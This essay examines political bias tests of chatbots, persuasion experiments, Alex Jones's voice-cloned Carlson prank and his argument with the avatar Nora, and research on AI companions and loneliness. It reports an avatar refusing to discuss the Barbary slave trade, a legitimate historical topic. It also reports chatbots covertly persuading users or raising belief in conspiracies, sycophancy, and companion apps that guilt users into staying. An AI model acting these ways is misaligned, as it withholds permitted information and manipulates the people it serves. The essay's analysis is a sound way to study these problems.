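Researchers began testing ChatGPT's politics soon after its release. A team from the Technical University of Munich and the University of Hamburg, whose preprint Brookings cites, gave it 630 political statements to agree or disagree with and called its orientation "pro-environmental, left-libertarian." David Rozado, a data scientist in New Zealand, gave it more than a dozen political quizzes and got similar results. He then trained a conservative version for less than $300, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Researcher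 Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*. Conservatives could fairly conclude that a company can choose its chatbot's politics cheaply, though the experiment doesn't show that OpenAI had chosen ChatGPT's.

Quizzes are a poor guide to ordinary use, however, because few people give ChatGPT a questionnaire when they want to ask about taxes or abortion. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option. Small changes in the wording of a question also changed the answers.

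In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) therefore tested whether readers notice a political slant in the models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers, which produced about 180,000 judgments. For 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats saw it too, so conservative sensitivity can't explain the result. Readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers found the answers more balanced.

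This is good evidence for the complaint that ChatGPT leaned left, though it measures perception. An answer can seem slanted because it is unfair or because the facts on that question favor one side. The same findings are weak evidence for a plot. The models from Musk's xAI came second for perceived slant, despite his complaints about ChatGPT. If a left-leaning clique had produced the slant on purpose, his models should have been free of it. Rival companies use much of the same text and similar guidelines, which could tilt all their models in the same direction without any agreement.

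Companies started publishing their own tests that fall. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) tested models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly liberal or conservative, and used another model to grade the answers. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Its answers were close to objective on neutral questions but more biased on emotional ones, and strongly liberal wording produced more bias than strongly conservative wording did.

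In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic (2025) ran a test closer to the old poem test. It sent models 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their political side, such as defending the Democrats' health policy or the Republicans', and scored how often the two replies were equally helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic used its own model as the main grader, so differences of a point or two mean little. The companies have all released newer models since, so these scores don't describe what people use now.

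The complaint about political bias became government policy in July 2025, when Trump signed an order on "preventing woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only models that met standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality." Rufo had attacked Biden's order for pushing AI companies toward a political goal, and Trump's order gave those companies a financial reason to satisfy Trump. Jones's worry about who controls these systems applies to both orders.

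### Can a chatbot change what people believe?

Political bias in a chatbot matters more if it changes users' views. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political decisions with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Those who talked to a biased chatbot moved toward its side after a few exchanges, even when it opposed their own party. The decisions concerned obscure policies and an imaginary city budget, on which few participants had firm views.

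Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a situation closer to the one Jones fears. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. Opinion moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

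The result counts against the idea that a chatbot can quietly reprogram its users. The hidden version could address the subject only when it came up and had to stay unnoticed, which probably kept it from making its best case. But more than a billion people use AI, and a 1-point shift in one direction could decide a close election if it held for candidates as well as for one economic policy. The experiment also doesn't show what a company could do by pushing on many subjects for years. It does suggest that open persuasion is a larger danger than hidden persuasion.

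Openly persuasive chatbots can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand published the main experiment in *Science* in September 2024, two weeks after Jones's interview. They had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and rate their belief from 0 to 100. Each person then had three written exchanges with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. Belief fell by 16.8 points on average, as Popular Science's *How an AI 'debunkbot' can change a conspiracy theorist's mind* reports, and most of the drop remained two months later. USC's *How ChatGPT Can Combat Conspiracy Theories* (2024) gives the same result as a 20 percent drop, because the average rating started at around 84.

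When someone brought up a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MKUltra mind-control experiments, the chatbot confirmed it and supplied more evidence. People also didn't need to think the chatbot was neutral for it to persuade them. Rand told Nieman Lab that the method still worked in a follow-up in which the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds. The most likely explanation is that the model could answer each person's particular evidence patiently and in detail, which a general fact-check could not do.

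Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others. A version without safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version did nearly the same. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies more favorably than the one that argued against them. When the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at spreading false beliefs.

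In both experiments, people typed their own questions and argued for themselves. Someone watching Jones interview ChatGPT hears only the questions Jones picks, and can't ask the chatbot for the evidence he leaves out.

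## AI that passes for a person: the cloned Carlson voice and the avatar Nora

On May 3, 2023, the comedian Chris James phoned Jones using a voice clone, AI-made speech that imitates a particular person, and Jones believed he was talking to Tucker Carlson. When Jones interviewed ChatGPT sixteen months later, in 2024, he knew he was questioning a program.

### The Carlson call

James works from Canada and streams his calls under the name Prank Stallone. The Daily Beast's *Meet the YouTube Prankster Driving Trump Republicans Crazy* lists Trump's former lawyer Rudy Giuliani and Representative Dan Crenshaw among his earlier targets. James announced the Jones call on Twitter the same day, in dated posts that Uproxx (2023) reproduces. He wrote that someone with Jones's and Carlson's cell numbers and an AI Carlson voice could "IN THEORY" have a full conversation with Jones, then added, "Anyways I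 just did that."

Voice-cloning software learns the general patterns of speech from recordings of many people. Given a sample of one person's voice, it can produce new sentences with that person's pitch, accent and rhythm, usually from typed text. Carlson had hosted a nightly Fox News program for more than six years, so samples were easy to find. James wrote that he "ran out of clips," which suggests he had made Carlson's lines in advance and played them over the phone. With only prepared clips, James would have struggled to answer an unexpected question, so Jones may have helped the illusion by doing much of the talking.

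Along with the cloned voice, Jones said, James had "faked his number," a trick called spoofing, in which a call displays a number other than the caller's own. Spoofing works because phone networks don't always check the number that arrives with a call. Someone who sees a friend's number expects the friend before anyone speaks, so the voice can be less convincing. The prank is therefore weak evidence of how well the clone would have worked on its own.

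James had promised to release the recording the following Monday. Covucci points out in *Alex Jones is demanding a prankster appear on his show* that the only proof before Jones spoke was James's word. Jones then confirmed the call on his Thursday program, and he had no reason to invent something so embarrassing.

### "You are going to get arrested"

Jones's reply ran for 15 minutes according to Vice's *Alex Jones Would Like You to Know He Was Brutally Pranked*, or a half-hour segment according to The Daily Beast's *Fuming Alex Jones Calls for Tucker Carlson Prankster to Be Arrested*. He told James, "you are going to get arrested for what you did yesterday," and said he would file a criminal complaint. He also accused James of "sexual threats, basically," which, according to Vice, referred to a crude joke James had made in Carlson's voice.

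At other moments Jones was milder. He said he didn't think Carlson would press charges, and he demanded that James come on the show to explain that "his intent was not to be mean." James wrote on May 4 that the two had since spoken by phone, and that Jones had pleaded with him to appear live and called him names when he declined. Jones did not respond when The Daily Beast asked whether he had filed a complaint.

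Jones had a point about the law. The United States bans spoofing when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, so the legality of the call depended on James's intent, which Jones wanted him to explain. But James had made a joke and taken no money, and he was in another country, which made a prosecution unlikely.

Jones also said, "We're gonna find out who you're working with, buddy." He gave no evidence that James was working with anyone, and James had been making such calls for years. Jones usually describes AI as a weapon of a powerful elite, but in this case a comedian had used it to prank him.

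Jones was right to warn of worse uses. He cited a mother who believed that scammers had cloned her daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping, and said, "This is just the beginning." The following January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The best defense is to hang up and call the person back on a number already known to be theirs, which would have connected Jones to the real Carlson or his voicemail.

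### The argument with Nora

On December 3, 2026, Jones posted clips of himself arguing with "Nora" and "Emma," AI-generated faces and voices that converse on video as people do. Nuance Labs, a Seattle company whose investors include Nvidia, makes both avatars. This time Jones knew he was talking to software, and he complained that it seemed human.

*Alex Jones Argues With AI, Which Promptly Hangs Up on Him* (Luciano, 2026) includes a transcript of the Nora clip. Jones asked the avatar its name. It gave one and said he was "clearly doing a bit." He denied this and said he wanted to ask about "Barbary pirates and white slavery." The avatar replied that it would happily discuss history, but that "the whole white slavery angle is a bit of a setup."

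Jones asked sarcastically whether "we can't talk about whites being enslaved." The avatar said, "I'm not going to be talked to like that," denied that this was the reason, and called the enslavement of white people "just a topic I stay out of."

Jones then lost his temper, or pretended to. He compared the avatar to the light that an anglerfish uses to lure smaller fish, and made chomping motions. He shouted that it was not a woman but "an aggressive AI company" feeding on lonely men, whom he also described with a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. The avatar said, "I'm sorry, but I have to end our call now," and disconnected. Jones called it a T-800, the killer robot from the *Terminator* films, and said he was exposing a fraud. He later brought it back and kept arguing.

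In Luciano's transcript, Nora refused to discuss white slaves but stayed on the line, and hung up only after Jones insulted it. Luciano's headline says the avatar "promptly" hung up, which could suggest that the question about slavery ended the call, but the refusal and the hang-up may have had different causes.

The refusal is the part that helps Jones's case, because the subject is real history and the avatar says it will happily discuss history. It has no good reason to avoid this topic. Pirates from the North African coast enslaved Europeans for centuries. Most of the captives were sailors from captured ships, but raiders also took people from coastal towns, including more than 100 from the Irish village of Baltimore in 1631.

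### A fair test of the refusal

Jones suggested that the avatar would not discuss the slavery of white people in particular. One call can't show that, because he changed several things at once. He chose an unusual subject, used a loaded phrase and sounded as if he was setting a trap.

A caller could test for a double standard by asking Nora about the Atlantic slave trade in the same tone, and with the same persistence when the avatar hesitated. Ten calls could be enough, five on each subject. If Nora refused all five Barbary questions and answered all five Atlantic ones, that would be strong evidence of a double standard. There are 252 ways to pick five calls out of ten, so if the subject made no difference, the five refusals would fall on exactly the Barbary calls only once in 252 times. If the avatar refused both subjects about equally often, the likelier explanation would be a general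 rule about slavery or a reaction to Jones's manner.

The caller could also try the question without the words "white slavery." A century ago Americans used that phrase for forced prostitution, and today some people bring up white slaves to play down the enslavement of Africans. Either association could trigger a filter that "the Barbary slave trade" would not. A filter that crude would be a fault in the product, but it would not mean that the history was banned.

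Testing whether Nora hung up because of the subject of slavery would require calls with the same insults in a conversation about cooking. If Nora ended those calls too, the subject was not the reason. Nuance Labs used the face and voice of the actress Courtney Goffney for the avatar Emma. In an interview with Skinner (2026), *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, Goffney said one of the things she liked was that Emma pushed back at rude comments.

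### What Nuance Labs says it built

The company released Emma on November 9, less than a month before Jones's clips. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) describes the underlying model as "full-duplex," meaning it takes in sound and video while producing its own, as people do when they nod or interrupt. The company compared the timing of the model's replies with that of real people's on 1,785 questions from recorded conversations. The two overlapped 89% of the time, against 35% for the next closest system. The comparison did not measure whether the replies were true or fair.

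Nuance Labs also says it gave the avatar Emma opinions and a willingness to disagree, because most chatbots are "agreeable to a fault." This sycophancy makes leading questions effective on ChatGPT. A product designed to resist sycophancy might well tell a hostile interviewer that he was setting it up, though the company was describing Emma rather than Nora.

The company responds to Jones's main complaint by saying that "Emma never claims to be human, and neither do our other personas," and that it refuses requests from developers who want a persona to make that claim. That would satisfy the first rule Harari proposed in 2023, that an AI must disclose what it is. In the transcript, Nora never says it is a woman or a person. But the company also advertises interaction "that feels human" and wants users to feel that they are talking to "*someone*." Jones is right that a person can know a face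 is artificial and still respond to it as a face. When Nora objected to being talked to "like that," he felt the objection as an appeal to his chivalry.

*Alex Jones vs. AI fembot. Even the chatbot had enough* (Mark, 2026) reproduces Jones's post about the Emma clip, in which he wrote that Emma "DENIES that she is programmed" and that he had exposed its "deception." The post quotes Jones's questions but none of Emma's answers, and Jones introduced the word "sentient." Engineers don't write such a model's replies line by line, so in a narrow sense nobody programmed them. But a denial would be false in the ordinary sense, since Nuance Labs says it designed the personality and trained the model to have it. Such a denial would be no better as evidence than ChatGPT's explanations of itself, and it wouldn't show an intention to deceive. It would still fit poorly with the company's promise that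 users will "always know" they are talking to an AI.

The coverage of the clips includes no response from Nuance Labs to Jones. Newsweek asked the company for comment for Skinner's article on Emma's popularity and reported no reply. According to the same article, the service is open only to adults and excludes residents of Texas, where Jones works, so it is unclear how he connected.

### Lonely men and AI companions

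When Jones accuses the company of feeding on lonely men, he assumes that lonely men are the ones who use such products and that the products harm them. There is some evidence for both assumptions, but much less than he would need to support the accusation.

Many people now treat AI as company. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with chatbots. A third of those, or about 9% of adults online, consider the chatbot a friend. The share is larger among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion. These users also reported more loneliness, but about 93% of everyone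 surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so most people with an AI companion also have a human friend.

There is little evidence of a male problem. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented personalities. A year later, men scored a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another) higher than women on using chatbots for companionship, but they were no more likely to confide in chatbots or use them intensively. Stanford Social Innovation Review does list men in their teens and 20s among the loneliest groups, along with the elderly.

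The link Gallup found could arise without AI making anyone lonely, if lonely people are more likely to try it. In an invented group of 100 young people, 40 are lonely. If half of the lonely ones and a fifth of the others try an AI companion, 20 of the 32 users (63%) will be lonely, compared with 20 of the 68 non-users (29%), even if the AI has no effect on anyone. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also make people both lonelier and more interested in a chatbot. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell from their findings which explanation was right.

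Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation, which the researchers measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that the link between chatbot use and later isolation was the more surprising and important result. It is also less secure, because it didn't hold on the broader, better measure, and an event such as a breakup could have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation.

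Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up intensive use of AI companions had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The effects were very small, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. Chatbot use and time with other people were both measured in that survey, so the researchers can't tell whether people saw others less because they used chatbots or used chatbots because they already saw others less. The risk may fall mostly on people who are already isolated. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with few social ties who sought emotional support from a companion.

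Experiments are better at isolating a cause, because chance decides who uses the AI. Their results don't fit Jones's picture:

- De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person.
- In a trial that *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes, 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for three weeks or played word games. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games proved more habit-forming.
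- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th.

The last experiment is the most favorable to Jones, but it studied ChatGPT rather than a companion. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for work and other practical tasks, and several said they had asked friends or colleagues for help when they went without it. A companion may relieve loneliness for an hour but, over a year, take up time that a person would have spent with friends. None of these studies tested avatars with moving faces, which could strengthen either effect.

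Even a proven harm would not show that Nuance Labs preys on anyone. To show that, Jones would need evidence that the company seeks out lonely men or designs its avatars to keep them from leaving. Some companion apps do something close to keeping users from leaving. De Freitas and two colleagues reported in 2025 that several popular ones often responded to a user's goodbye by pleading or making the user feel guilty, which kept people talking. In Jones's clip, the avatar ended the conversation while he was demanding that someone put it back on the screen.
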